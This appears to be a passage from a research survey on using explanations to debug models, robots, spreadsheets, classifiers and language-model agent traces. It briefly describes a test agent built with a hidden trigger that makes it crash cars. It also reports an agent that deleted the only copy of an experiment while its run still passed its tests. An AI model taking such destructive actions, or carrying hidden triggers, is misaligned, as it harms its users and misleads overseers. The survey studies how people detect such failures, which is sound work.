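Olson and colleagues chose which moments people saw, whereas a tool called ASQ-IT lets people search an agent's past behaviour themselves. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes the tool in detail. In the main example, the agent drives a car on a simulated four-lane road. Users pick from menus how a clip should begin and end, and can add a condition on what happens in between. ASQ-IT translates their choices into temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. For example, "lane-1 U behind" means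 that the car stays in lane 1 until it is behind another car. The tool then searches its recordings and plays up to four matching clips.

Forty people took a test on the query menus after about ten minutes of training. On four of the six questions, about 90% chose the right answer from four options. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

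To test debugging, the researchers built an agent that drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car beside it in the lane below. From then on, it tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students had to work out what triggered the change. Eight used ASQ-IT, a tool that let them make queries, and the other five watched clips of important and varied moments chosen by a program called HIGHLIGHTS. An earlier paper on the tool, *ASQ-IT* (2023), reports that people who could make queries did better and were more open to new hypotheses.

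Queries probably help with this fault because a student who suspects lane 2 can ask for clips that start there, see that the car often drives normally, and look for what other conditions the fault requires. A fixed set of clips may not show both normal and faulty driving from that lane. But thirteen people is a very small sample, and they too knew there was a trigger to find.

### What practitioners do

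Surveys by Bhatt and colleagues and by Moshkovitz and colleagues found that debugging is a common use of explanations in practice, but neither measured how often explanations led anyone to a defect. Researchers who watched practitioners at work saw them use explanations successfully in some cases and misread them in others.

Kaur and colleagues (2020) gave eleven data scientists SHAP and GAM explanations of models trained on damaged data. One defect was missing values in people's ages. Four of the eleven mentioned it, according to Chen and colleagues, who later reused this defect. Three mentioned redundant features, where two columns contain the same information. This defect is easy to misread because a model can divide the importance of that information between the two columns, so each looks less important than it is. Kaur and colleagues also saw data scientists over-trust the tools and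 misread their output. The study had no group without explanations, so nobody knows how many would have found the defects from the data alone.

A later study, *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022), gave practitioners more kinds of explanation. Eighteen machine-learning practitioners each spent about an hour with a faulty classifier for ten species of bird, deciding whether it was ready for use and, if not, what to improve. The researchers had planted several defects. For example, cacti appeared in all the training photos of Gila woodpeckers and in no others, so the model used cacti to recognise the species. Some training photos of pine grosbeaks showed only the red males, so the model tended to mistake the yellow females for goldfinches.

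Participants could look at heatmaps, a table of which species the model confused, and statistics on how often it used features such as "cactus" or "red". They could also search for images with a particular feature and read notes on how an expert would recognise each species. Two-thirds of them identified defects, with an average of 3.5 and a maximum of seven. They typically combined several kinds of explanation. For instance, someone might see a cactus highlighted in one heatmap, then use the statistics to check whether the model relied on cacti in general. Many also suggested specific repairs, and five wanted to split a class, for example by separating male and female grosbeaks.

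Participants were much worse at finding defects that did not cause visible errors. They concentrated on species that the model got wrong and did not consider that the model might make a correct prediction for a bad reason unless the researchers prompted them. A few came across such defects while investigating something else. Some assumed that the features highlighted in a correct prediction must be the right ones.

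Over-trust contributed to other mistakes. Only two participants asked how the program calculated the heatmaps, and four questioned whether the statistics described what the model really used. Several formed a theory from a few images and did not check it. One decided that the model relied too heavily on colour for most species, treated further images as confirmation, and stopped looking for other defects.

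Balayn and colleagues had no comparison group either. The confusion table and the photos alone would have revealed some of the defects. The researchers also discussed four specific failures with every participant after letting them explore freely. The study is better evidence about how people use explanations than about how many extra defects explanations reveal.

### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in at least four ways that could affect their results: whether people knew what to look for, whether they could ask their own questions, how expert they were, and whether anyone worked without explanations.

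| Study | Participants | What they knew | Could they ask their own questions? | Comparison without explanations? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 80 online workers | The exact defect, from practice examples | No | Yes | SHAP and GAM helped |
| Olson and colleagues | 60 non-experts | One of two agents was faulty | No | Only their own earlier answers | Altered images helped |
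| *ASQ-IT* | 13 graduate students | Something triggered bad driving | Eight of them | No | Queries beat fixed clips |
| Balayn and colleagues | 18 practitioners | The model might need improvement | Yes | No | Two-thirds succeeded |
| Kruschel and colleagues | 42 professionals | The model made errors | Half of them | No | Chat was no better than fixed help |
| Im and colleagues | 43 people with some experience | They had to choose the better model | No | Yes | No significant gain |
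| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 3,800 online workers | Nothing, unless warned | No | Yes | Worse, unless warned |

Some studies did not test how many defects people find without explanations, which makes their results look better than they should. Balayn and colleagues' participants found many defects, but they might have found nearly as many without heatmaps. Studies that included this comparison more often found no benefit, as with the fraud analysts and the Python programmers. But missing comparisons cannot explain all the disagreement between studies, because Chen and colleagues included a comparison in their experiment on damaged data and still found that SHAP and GAM explanations helped.

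**Follow-up questions.** Being able to ask questions helps only if people ask them. Half of Balayn and colleagues' participants never used the search, although it was a good way to test a theory, and users of the Java Whyline asked almost no why-not questions. The kind of answer may also matter. Each ASQ-IT query produced new evidence about the agent, whereas the chat assistant for bike rentals mainly helped people interpret graphs they could already see. That might explain why ASQ-IT helped and the chat assistant didn't, but both samples are too small to tell.

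**Expertise.** Practitioners with little experience of image models often did not know where to begin, and most of the people who found fewer than two defects were in this group. But three of the most experienced participants also found fewer than two, because they did not usually examine features when debugging. Experienced people tended to stick to familiar heatmaps, while the others moved more freely between types of explanation. Knowledge of the subject mattered too. Two participants worked out the difference between two woodpeckers but missed the clue about males and females because they never checked the notes on grosbeaks.

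**Knowing what to look for** is the factor with the strongest support, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested it directly by giving the warning to a random half of their participants. The results on missing values also fit. Four of eleven data scientists mentioned that defect while exploring freely, whereas Chen and colleagues' online workers, who had practised on labelled examples, recognised it about two-thirds of the time with the same types of explanation. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the workers answered a yes-or-no question and could guess. In Adebayo and colleagues' study of dog-breed classifiers, only people who had both a warning and a concept-based explanation rejected the defective model.

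A person or program must identify a possible problem before anyone can be warned about it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to flag unusual inputs. Such a model could have flagged a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, but probably not the asthma pattern, because it isn't unusual for a pneumonia patient to have asthma. They also suggest asking people for their own estimate before showing them the model's, and hiding the formula until someone asks for it.

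## How can a system tell its users about a fault and let them correct it?

Someone who uses a robot, a spreadsheet or an email filter usually cannot read its code or retrain it, yet may be the only person present when it goes wrong. The system can help by reporting a likely fault, so the user doesn't have to suspect one first, and by offering an explanation the user can edit. Experiments give both ideas some support, but users' corrections can also be wrong.

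### Robots that explain why they stopped

According to *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), a non-expert working with a robot needs to understand why it failed, and whether and how they can help. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) tested which information helps people understand this. A simulated robot had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It got stuck for one of six reasons, each requiring a different fix that only a person could make.

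Seventy people recruited online first tried to identify the cause and remedy of six failures without an explanation. They then did the same for twelve more failures, with one of four kinds of explanation or with none.

| Content of the explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object |
| Failed action and cause | It could not find the object because something hides it |
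| Last successful action and failed action | It finished scanning but could not find the object |
| All three | It finished scanning but could not find the object because something hides it |

Explanations helped most when they named the cause of the failure. People who learned the cause improved more at identifying failures than people who learned only which action had failed, and more at choosing remedies than people who had no explanation. Mentioning the last successful action also seemed to help, but the evidence is weaker, because explanations that did so were significantly better than no explanation but not than the other explanations. Explanations that gave the failed action, the cause and the last successful action did best overall, and were especially useful for failures with no visible sign, such as a fault in the robot's software.

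Unsurprisingly, people diagnose a failure better when someone tells them the cause, but getting the robot to identify the cause is harder. In the first study, the researchers knew each cause and wrote the explanations themselves. They then trained small neural networks to write explanations from the robot's position, its surroundings and the status of its actions. In an office not used in training, the networks produced exactly the right sentence about 82% of the time. They sometimes confused an object that was too far away with one that was too close to other objects, which would lead the user to try the wrong fix.

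In a second study, with 41 people, the generated explanations worked about as well as handwritten ones. However, Das and colleagues had chosen the network that performed best out of ten on the same office scenes, so the chosen network would probably do worse somewhere new.

Some later work measures what people think of the robot instead. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people assemble puzzles with a robot that was made to fail. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to close its gripper around one. Afterwards it either carried on silently, apologised and said that something might have gone wrong, or apologised and named the mistake. People rated the robot as more trustworthy and intelligent with either apology than when it was silent.

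The vague apology improved ratings without telling anyone what was wrong, so high ratings don't mean that an explanation helps people diagnose a fault. The robot that named its mistake also corrected misplaced and dropped pieces itself, which may partly explain its higher ratings. But people seem to want a spoken account. In *RFM-HRI* (2026), a study of robots that fetch medical items, 63.9% of users preferred the robot to speak openly about a failure, and this preference did not differ significantly between types of failure.

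A user may also need to ask why a robot hasn't offered to do something. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted arm that offers its user a menu of possible actions. If grasping a particular cup is missing from the menu, the user can ask why. The robot explains what blocks the task, and they work together to remove the obstacle. In a pilot, the robot then offered the blocked tasks again and completed them. The experimenters gave the commands themselves, so the pilot demonstrates the procedure but doesn't show that a wheelchair user could carry it out.

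Most of these remedies fix the situation without changing the robot. Moving a carton closer lets the robot finish, but if its gripper often fails to close, an engineer still has to find out why.

### Explaining why a spreadsheet cell looks wrong

A tool that flags a probable fault shows the user where to look, so the explanation only needs to describe what is wrong there. In *Explaining Software Fault Predictions to Spreadsheet Users*, Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues studied this with SmellChecker, which uses machine learning to give each formula in a spreadsheet a suspiciousness score. It bases the score on 64 measurements, such as how many other cells the formula refers to.

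The researchers gave 120 experienced spreadsheet users a spreadsheet from the energy company Enron in which SmellChecker had marked three faulty cells. In one, a sum stopped at row 30 when it should have included row 31. Participants had to say in their own words what was wrong with each formula, and two researchers scored each answer from 0 to 2 without knowing which explanation the participant had seen.

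| What participants saw | Information about the faulty sum | Average understanding (0–2) | Usability rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | How suspicious the cell was | 1.40 | 67 |
| Bar chart | The three measurements that mattered most, according to LIME | 1.12 | 68 |
| Automatic text | The same three measurements as general sentences, one of which suggested a missing reference | 1.58 | 80 |
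| Human explanation | Exactly which cell was missing from the sum | 1.83 | 82 |

Mukhtar and colleagues conclude that well-designed explanations in plain language help people understand faults. Their results support this for the human explanations, which were significantly better than the score alone for one of the three cells. The automatic text was not significantly better than the score alone for any cell. It significantly outperformed only the bar chart, and only for the most complex fault. There was limited room for improvement because many participants could work out the problem from the formula once they knew which cell to inspect.

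The results for the bar chart are more worrying. Some participants misread it, and on average those who saw it understood the faults slightly less well than people who saw only a score. Yet they trusted the tool as much as people who read the automatic text. This may be because a chart of numbers looks authoritative even to someone who cannot interpret it.

Every marked cell was faulty, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. Mukhtar and colleagues point out that a clear explanation might help a user see that a marked formula is correct, but might also persuade the user to change it.

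### Letting users edit the explanation

Suppose an email program files a message about hockey under baseball. Users usually correct this by moving the message to the right folder, but the program must then infer why it belongs there. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) proposed in *Explanatory Debugging* that the program should explain its prediction and the user should correct the explanation. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) set out seven principles for doing this in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* and built a prototype, EluciDebug.

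| Principle | How EluciDebug applies it |
|---|---|
| Be sound: don't describe the model as simpler than it is | It displays both things that decide a prediction, the words in the message and the size of each folder |
| Be complete: don't leave out anything important | It lists every word the classifier can use |
| Don't overwhelm | It starts with only ten words, because tests found no gain from using up to 50 |
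| Be actionable | Users can add or remove words, and drag a bar to change a word's importance |
| Be reversible | Users can undo any number of changes to the words |
| Always honour feedback | Changes take effect at once and don't fade as the training data grow |
| Reveal small changes | Arrows mark each rise or fall in confidence, and a grey background marks messages whose predicted topic has just changed |

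The first three principles pull against one another, as in the earlier conflict between completeness and brevity. Kulesza and colleagues partly avoided the problem by choosing a model simple enough to explain in full. It is a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies together the probabilities of a message's words under each topic, along with the share of training messages on that topic. The probability of a word w for topic c is

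P(w | c) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

F is the number of times the word appears in the training messages on that topic. The extra count p, normally 1, stops a word that has never appeared from getting a probability of zero. The sums run over all the words the classifier uses.

When a user drags a word's bar upwards, EluciDebug increases p. Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which appear 40 times in total in the hockey messages, and "Stanley" appears three times. Its probability is (1 + 3) / (10 + 40), or 8%. If the user raises p for "Stanley" from 1 to 11, the probability becomes (11 + 3) / (20 + 40), or 23%.

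If p stayed at 11, this correction would weaken as the training data grew. With ten times as much data, the probability would be (11 + 30) / (20 + 400), or about 10%, and the user might think the program had ignored the change. EluciDebug therefore increases the extra counts in proportion to the real ones, which keeps the probability at 23%.

### The EluciDebug experiment

The experiment had 77 participants with little or no programming experience. They spent 30 minutes improving a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into hockey and baseball. The classifier began with ten labelled messages, and another 1,185 were available. Forty participants used EluciDebug, and the other 37 used a version without explanations or word editing, in which they could only label messages.

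The researchers measured the classifiers with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a classifier finds most of the messages on a topic and is usually right when it assigns that topic.

| | EluciDebug | Labelling only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled (average) | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with the words used in the session | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 after retraining on every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
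| Understanding of the classifier (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People with EluciDebug added about 34 words on average and removed seven of the original ten. Each of their actions improved the classifier about twice as much as an action in the other group. But when the researchers retrained the classifiers using every available word (third row), the other group did better, having labelled four times as many messages. Editing explanations is therefore most useful when labelled examples are scarce, for instance when someone has just created a new folder. The editing tools also seem to have discouraged labelling, since three people with EluciDebug labelled nothing.

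The gain in understanding is harder to interpret because the test partly measured whether people could read a display of the important words, which only the EluciDebug group had in front of them during the test. The gain came mostly from words with no obvious link to a topic, which the classifier used because they happened to appear in its training messages. Most people in both groups got every question about folder size wrong, even though EluciDebug showed folder sizes in a graph beside each prediction.

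One group had both explanations and editing tools while the other had neither, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations would have helped without the editing tools. It also tested a classifier that was trained on too little data, rather than one with a hidden defect that users had to notice.

### Marking an explanation as wrong

Neural networks have no list of word weights to edit, so explanatory interactive learning lets users correct the explanation of a single prediction instead. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a loop of two steps. In a debugging session, the system shows the user some items with its predictions and explanations, and the user marks features that the model should not be using. In the update step, the system uses these marks to change the model.

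One way to change it is to add a penalty to the training loss. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced a well-known version in 2017. In simplified form, it is

loss = Σₙ L(yₙ, f(xₙ)) + λ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ × ∂f(xₙ)/∂xₙᵢ)²

The first part is the ordinary loss, which compares the model's outputs f(xₙ) with the correct answers yₙ. The second part is a penalty, in which Aₙᵢ is 1 if the user has marked feature i of example n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Because the penalty uses the gradient, training can lower it only by making the model less sensitive to the marked features. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the ordinary loss.

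The wolf-and-husky formula from earlier gave snow a weight of 1.5. If a user marks the snow in a photo, that photo adds 1.5² × λ, or 2.25λ, to the loss. Reducing the weight to 0.2 would cut this to 0.04λ. If all the wolves in the training photos stand in snow, reducing the weight would not lower the ordinary loss, so the mark supplies information that the labels lack. The model will keep using the snow if λ is too small, but if λ is too large, training may suppress the marked features and make the model less accurate.

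*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) lists many variations on this approach. In some, users mark concepts or training examples instead of parts of the input. Others, such as CAIPI, change the training data instead of the loss, for example by adding copies of the wolf photo with the snow replaced. Teso and colleagues find that no general method yet satisfies all the principles behind EluciDebug.

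The system usually chooses which items to show users, often those it is least certain about. This saves effort but can hide a shortcut. For example, a model that has learned to rely on snow to recognize wolves may be very confident about a wolf in snow, so the system may not show that image. Teso and colleagues note that some methods let users pick the items themselves.

### Why people leave recommenders uncorrected

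Recommenders offer a simpler kind of correction by letting users edit what the system assumes about their tastes. Jannach and colleagues describe Shopr, a mobile shopping program that explains a suggestion by saying that the user currently likes blue. Tapping the word "blue" opens a screen for choosing other colours, and the recommendations change immediately.

Few people use such features, even when they understand them. In a survey about Amazon's version, about 75% of participants found the option to exclude an item from their profile clear or could guess what it meant, but only about 8% had used it. When the researchers asked a second group why they would not use it, about a third said they had no interest in recommendations, and about a quarter said it was too much effort. Another quarter feared bad consequences, such as permanent changes to their profile. An undo button like EluciDebug's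 would address that fear, but not the more common problem that people don't care enough to correct the system.

### Corrections that make a model worse

Kulesza and colleagues warn that users' feedback can make predictions worse, which is one reason they want every change to be reversible. One danger is that a correction fits only the few examples the user has seen. Someone who reads a hockey message about a Detroit team might raise the weight of "Detroit", and the classifier would then misfile messages about the city's baseball team. EluciDebug reduces this risk by showing users which messages contain a word before they add it.

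The penalised loss has a similar weakness. It penalises sensitivity only on the examples users have marked, so a flexible network could learn to ignore snow in those photos and still use it in others. The marks also don't specify what the model should use instead, so it might switch to another shortcut, such as a pale sky. Developers can check for both problems by testing the corrected model on unmarked photos, including some of wolves without snow. There is little direct evidence of how often corrections overfit in practice.

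There is some evidence about the quality of users' corrections. In the first of two experiments by Pesenti and colleagues, 359 people reviewed 40 blurred photos, each with a box that supposedly marked the face an image classifier had detected. They had six seconds to confirm or move each box. There was no classifier; the researchers had placed the boxes themselves, 60% of them correctly. The table compares how much of the face the boxes covered before and after participants reviewed them. The figures for the original boxes are calculated from the number of boxes of each kind.

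| | Original boxes | Participants' boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes that were correct | 100% | 80% |
| Boxes that were wrong | 12.5% | 69% |
| Easy photos | 65% | 88% |
| Difficult photos | 65% | 62% |

People greatly improved the wrong boxes but also moved some correct ones. On easy photos, the gains were much larger than the losses. Pesenti and colleagues describe the feedback as generally good, which is fair for the full set of photos. But on difficult photos, the participants left the boxes slightly worse overall, so a system that accepted every correction would have gained nothing. The blur and the time limit made the task artificially hard, although users of real systems may also face cases they find hard to judge.

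### Whether the order of examples matters

The same experiments, published in December 2025, tested for order effects, in which people judge the same items differently depending on the sequence. An earlier study by Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a system succeed early came to rely on it too much, while people who saw early errors underestimated it. Participants in that study could not correct the system, but if the same effect occurred during debugging, users' corrections would depend on which items the system displayed first.

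In the first experiment, everyone saw the same photos, but the share of correct boxes rose from 40% to 80% halfway through for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third. The clearest effect was on difficult photos with wrong boxes, where the boxes of people who saw most of the errors early overlapped the wrong ones by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other two groups. All three groups rated the system's accuracy and trustworthiness almost identically.

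The second experiment, with 354 people, tested whether impressions of a model carry over after an update. In the first session, the boxes were correct 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. Participants were then told that the model had been updated, and all saw the same second session, with 60% correct. In that session, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they agreed with the model, and the accuracy of their corrections differed by at most two percentage points. People may judge a system afresh when they know it has changed.

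These results suggest that order is a minor problem for this kind of correction. They may not apply to harder judgements, such as a radiologist deciding whether a heatmap makes sense, which leave more room for doubt than recognising a face. Pesenti and colleagues also describe an earlier finding by Honeycutt and colleagues that letting people correct a model lowered their trust in it and their estimate of its accuracy, whatever the order.

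### Debugging as training for users

Looking for faults in a system might teach people when to follow its advice. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested this in *To Err Is AI!* with 234 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. For each review, participants made their own decision, then saw an AI system's answer with the most influential words highlighted, and could change their minds. The system was right 80% of the time.

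After judging ten reviews, three of the four groups did a debugging exercise on eight more. They judged whether the system's answer was right, adjusted the highlighted words, and received feedback. Half of the answers in the exercise were wrong, and half of the explanations were unhelpful. The control group treated the same eight reviews as ordinary tasks, without feedback. Everyone then judged another ten reviews.

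The exercise did not help people estimate the system's performance or rely on it more appropriately. In the groups that did the exercise, accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, a statistically significant drop. When the system disagreed with their first decision, they adopted its answer 28% of the time, down from 34%. That rate fell more, from 39% to 29%, among people who had seen the system's worst examples first.

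He and colleagues suggest that early exposure to the system's weaknesses discouraged people from relying on it. The evidence for this is weak, because changes in reliance did not differ significantly among the four groups, one of which was a control. Fatigue could also have contributed, since participants took an average of 51 minutes to finish a study planned to last 30.

The exercise may also have made participants trust the system even less, when they already trusted it too little. After the first ten reviews, participants across all four groups guessed that the system had got about 5.8 right, when the true figure was eight. The exercise then showed them a system that was wrong half the time. People who trust a system too much might benefit more from such practice, but this experiment could not test that.

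## How are the failures of language-model agents explained to developers?

A developer whose agent has failed can usually see everything the agent did, and can change its instructions, tools or code. But it is hard to find the step that caused the failure in a long record where most steps look reasonable. Some tools classify the failure or identify the step that caused it. Others draw the run as a diagram or let the developer rerun it from an edited step. Small experiments suggest that such tools speed up diagnosis, but there is less evidence that they lead to better repairs.

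### What a trace contains

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides each step of a trace into the agent's stated reasoning, its action, and the result. The action is often a tool call, such as a command to open a file, and the result may be the file's contents or an error message. The stated reasoning may not match what the model computed, a problem discussed in the next section.

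Consider an invented agent that has to report which month had the most orders:

| Step | What the agent did | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listed the files | An order file and a readme |
| 2 | Read the start of the order file and decided that dates put the month first | Dates such as 03/04/2025 |
| 3 | Wrote a script to count orders by month | File saved |
| 4 | Tested the script on 20 rows | No errors |
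| 5 | Ran the script on the whole file | Error in row 412: 13/04/2025 has no valid month |
| 6 | Changed the script to skip invalid dates | File saved |
| 7 | Ran the script again | A count for each month |
| 8 | Answered "March" | Task complete |

The agent never opened the readme, which documents that dates put the day first. The error appears at step 5, but its cause is at step 2. An explanation based on the error message would attribute the failure to row 412, although that row is correct. Step 6 then removes the only warning, and the last two steps look fine.

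Real traces are longer. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs in which human annotators marked the first mistake. The runs averaged 28 steps for software repairs and 33 for terminal tasks, and some reached 200. In software runs, a step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% after a wrong one. For terminal tasks, the figures were 5% and 58%. Many late errors are therefore consequences of earlier ones, and fixing them one by one leaves the cause in place. In 84% of failed runs on these two kinds of task, the final step looked correct.

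A successful run can include a serious mistake. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, yet the run passed its tests. A developer who opens only the traces of failed runs would miss the deletion.

### Classifying failures

Classification can show a developer which kinds of failure are common across many runs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes MAST, a scheme that sorts the failures in more than 1,600 traces from teams of agents into 14 types. *TraceSIR* (2026) condenses long traces into diagnostic reports that cover either one run or several together.

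Narrow categories are hard to apply consistently. Rahman and colleagues had two language models sort mistakes into 10 families and 88 narrower categories. Agreement between the models was 0.66 for families but only 0.30 for the narrower categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A category can also describe how a run ended without explaining why. Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, classified 32 failures of a coding agent, 18 of them as "exceeded iteration limit without progress". Joshi deliberately varied the limit, setting it as low as one attempt in some runs, so this category partly reflects the experiment's settings.

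### Finding the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error by asking what would happen if someone corrected it. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ′ be the same run with the action at step t replaced by a correct one and the later steps adjusted to follow from it. The error at step t is decisive if

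Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

A run can contain several decisive errors, so Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest. In the invented run, the agent would have reached the right answer if it had either read the dates correctly at step 2 or reread them at step 6. Both errors are decisive, so the label would go to step 2.

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total on the labels and were unsure about 15–30% of them. In 2025, the best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure was right 53.5% of the time, but the best method for identifying the responsible step was right only 14.2% of the time.

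Scores have since risen, partly because researchers changed how they present the trace to the model. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one model turns each trace into a graph whose links show where later work reused something faulty from earlier work. A second model follows the links backwards from the failure and checks each one against the original log, much as TEIRESIAS worked back from *Pseudomonas*. With Anthropic's Opus 5, this method found the exact step in 55.2% of failures from automatically generated teams of agents, compared with 46.4% when the model only read the log, a gain of 11 traces out of 125. A simpler change, grouping consecutive steps by the same agent, helped two weaker models far more, raising one from 21% to 48% and the other from 20% to 45%.

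On the other part of Who&When, which uses a hand-built team of agents, the graph method found only 29.3% of the decisive steps. *ReCast* (2026), published two months later, reports the best results among the methods it compared, both on the two parts of Who&When and on a newer benchmark, TraceElephant. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) includes software tasks that average about 120 steps. Rahman and colleagues tested six general-purpose models on TRAVERSE, a benchmark drawn from their own annotated runs.

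| Benchmark | Exact step found | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated teams | 55% | Bakish and colleagues |
| Who&When, hand-built team | 29% | Bakish and colleagues |
| TraceElephant, two agent systems | 36% and 27% | *ReCast* |
| AFTraj-2K | 84% | *ReCast* |
| SWE-Bench Pro, long software tasks | 24% | *TRAJDEBUG* |
| TRAVERSE, software repairs | 27% | Rahman and colleagues |
| TRAVERSE, terminal tasks | 32% | Rahman and colleagues |
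| TRAVERSE, scientific analysis | 63% | Rahman and colleagues |

Results vary too widely for a single figure to describe how well models attribute failures. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes single-agent runs from a successor benchmark, Who&When Pro, from its tests because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". The scientific runs in TRAVERSE averaged 10 steps, far fewer than the others, which probably made them easier.

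Attempts to locate an agent's mistake often miss by only a few steps, which may be good enough for a person. Bakish and colleagues' method came within three steps of the labelled step in 84% of failures from generated teams. GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 22% of TRAVERSE's software runs and came within three steps in 49%. Training also helps, as a small model that Rahman and colleagues trained on annotated runs located first mistakes more accurately than much larger general-purpose models.

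*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find every error in a trace, not just the decisive one. It includes 148 annotated traces, and the best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. That result dates from May 2025, so it is a poor guide to current models. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), the traces contain 841 errors, and the strictest measure requires a model to correctly identify both an error's location and its category.

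Telling whether a run failed is easier than finding the mistake, but models still make many errors. When GPT-5.5 flagged a TRAVERSE software run as failed, it was right 61% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the failures.

### Does every failure have a decisive step?

High scores can result from how the failures were labeled. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents that often failed by giving up. On three sets of these runs, a rule that always named the last step, without reading anything, matched the label 67–96% of the time. When an agent gave up, it could still have completed the task, so no earlier step had ruined the run, and by convention the label marked the point where the agent stopped.

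Naagarajan and Streif looked for steps that made failure unavoidable by checking, after each step, whether the correct actions could still achieve the goal. For one model, only 66 of 596 failures (11%) contained such a step. Across other agents and tasks, the share ranged from 0% to 87%. This test is stricter than Zhang and colleagues' definition. In the invented run, the agent could have reread the dates at any time before it answered, so neither step 2 nor step 6 would count.

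This criticism applies less to the recent Who&When scores than to the original ones. For generated teams, always naming the first step is right 16% of the time, well below the recent score of 55%. For the hand-built team, always naming the last step is right 12% of the time, compared with 9% for Zhang and colleagues' best method in 2025.

Even an accurate label may leave out much of what went wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that about 43% of failed runs had no single turning point because the failure built up gradually. Naagarajan and Streif report that 81% of the TRAIL traces they examined contain more than one error, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that some Who&When Pro runs have several acceptable answers. Listing several likely steps would often be more accurate than presenting one as the cause.

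### Rerunning from an edited step

A developer can test whether a step caused a failure by changing that step and letting the agent continue. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that blaming a failure on something in an agent's history requires running the alternative. A single success after the change is weak evidence, because a language model can act differently each time. The developer should therefore rerun the agent from the same point several times with the change and several times without it.

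*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, a coding-agent tool released in November that combines reruns with a diagram. Each action is a node, failed actions are red, and a node's size and opacity show how long the action took and how much text the model processed. Users can start a new branch from any earlier node and keep the work before it. One user, who had asked for a web application that suggests meals, disliked the visual style the agent chose. The user branched off just before development began and told the agent to agree on the design first. The new branch kept the earlier discussion of features.

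Another user's trace contained three red nodes. One was a temporary limit on web searches, which did no lasting harm. The other two were an overlong command and an invalid tool call, and both happened because the agent had no tool for writing files. It had tried to fit a whole document into one command instead. The defect was in the agent's configuration before the run started, so a method that must identify one step as the original mistake would have identified a symptom.

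The user found this explanation in a summary at the end of the run. This somewhat weakens the case for the diagram, which had shown where the errors were but not what they had in common. It also fits poorly with Yan and colleagues' earlier interviews, in which 12 experienced users doubted the reliability of summaries that agents write about themselves and wanted evidence from observable actions.

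Branching repairs a run but leaves the agent unchanged. VibeTrace is therefore designed to turn corrections into written instructions for later tasks. When Yan and colleagues tested this with simulated feedback, the agent's success rate on 20 new software tasks rose from 65% to 68% over five repetitions. The rate varied by about three points between repetitions, so the gain may be due to chance.

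### Do explained traces help developers?

Joshi's system, published in March 2026, turns a coding agent's trace into a report with a diagram of the run, an explanation of why it failed, and recommended fixes. Joshi tested it on ten developers and ten people in jobs such as design and product management. Each person saw three failures, one as a raw trace, one with an explanation from a general-purpose language model of their choice, and one with the report. Two reviewers rated the fixes that participants proposed.

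| | Raw trace | General-purpose explanation | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers: minutes to understand | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Developers: accuracy on the cause | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Developers: quality of fix (1–5) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Others: minutes to understand | 12.8 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Others: accuracy on the cause | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Others: quality of fix (1–5) | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

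The differences are large, but each person saw only one failure in each format, so an easy or hard example could have a big effect on the results. The ratings of the fixes are especially hard to interpret because the report already contained recommendations that participants could repeat. Nobody applied the fixes to see whether they worked. The paper is also inconsistent, counting one planning failure among the 32 in a table but later putting planning failures at 43.8%.

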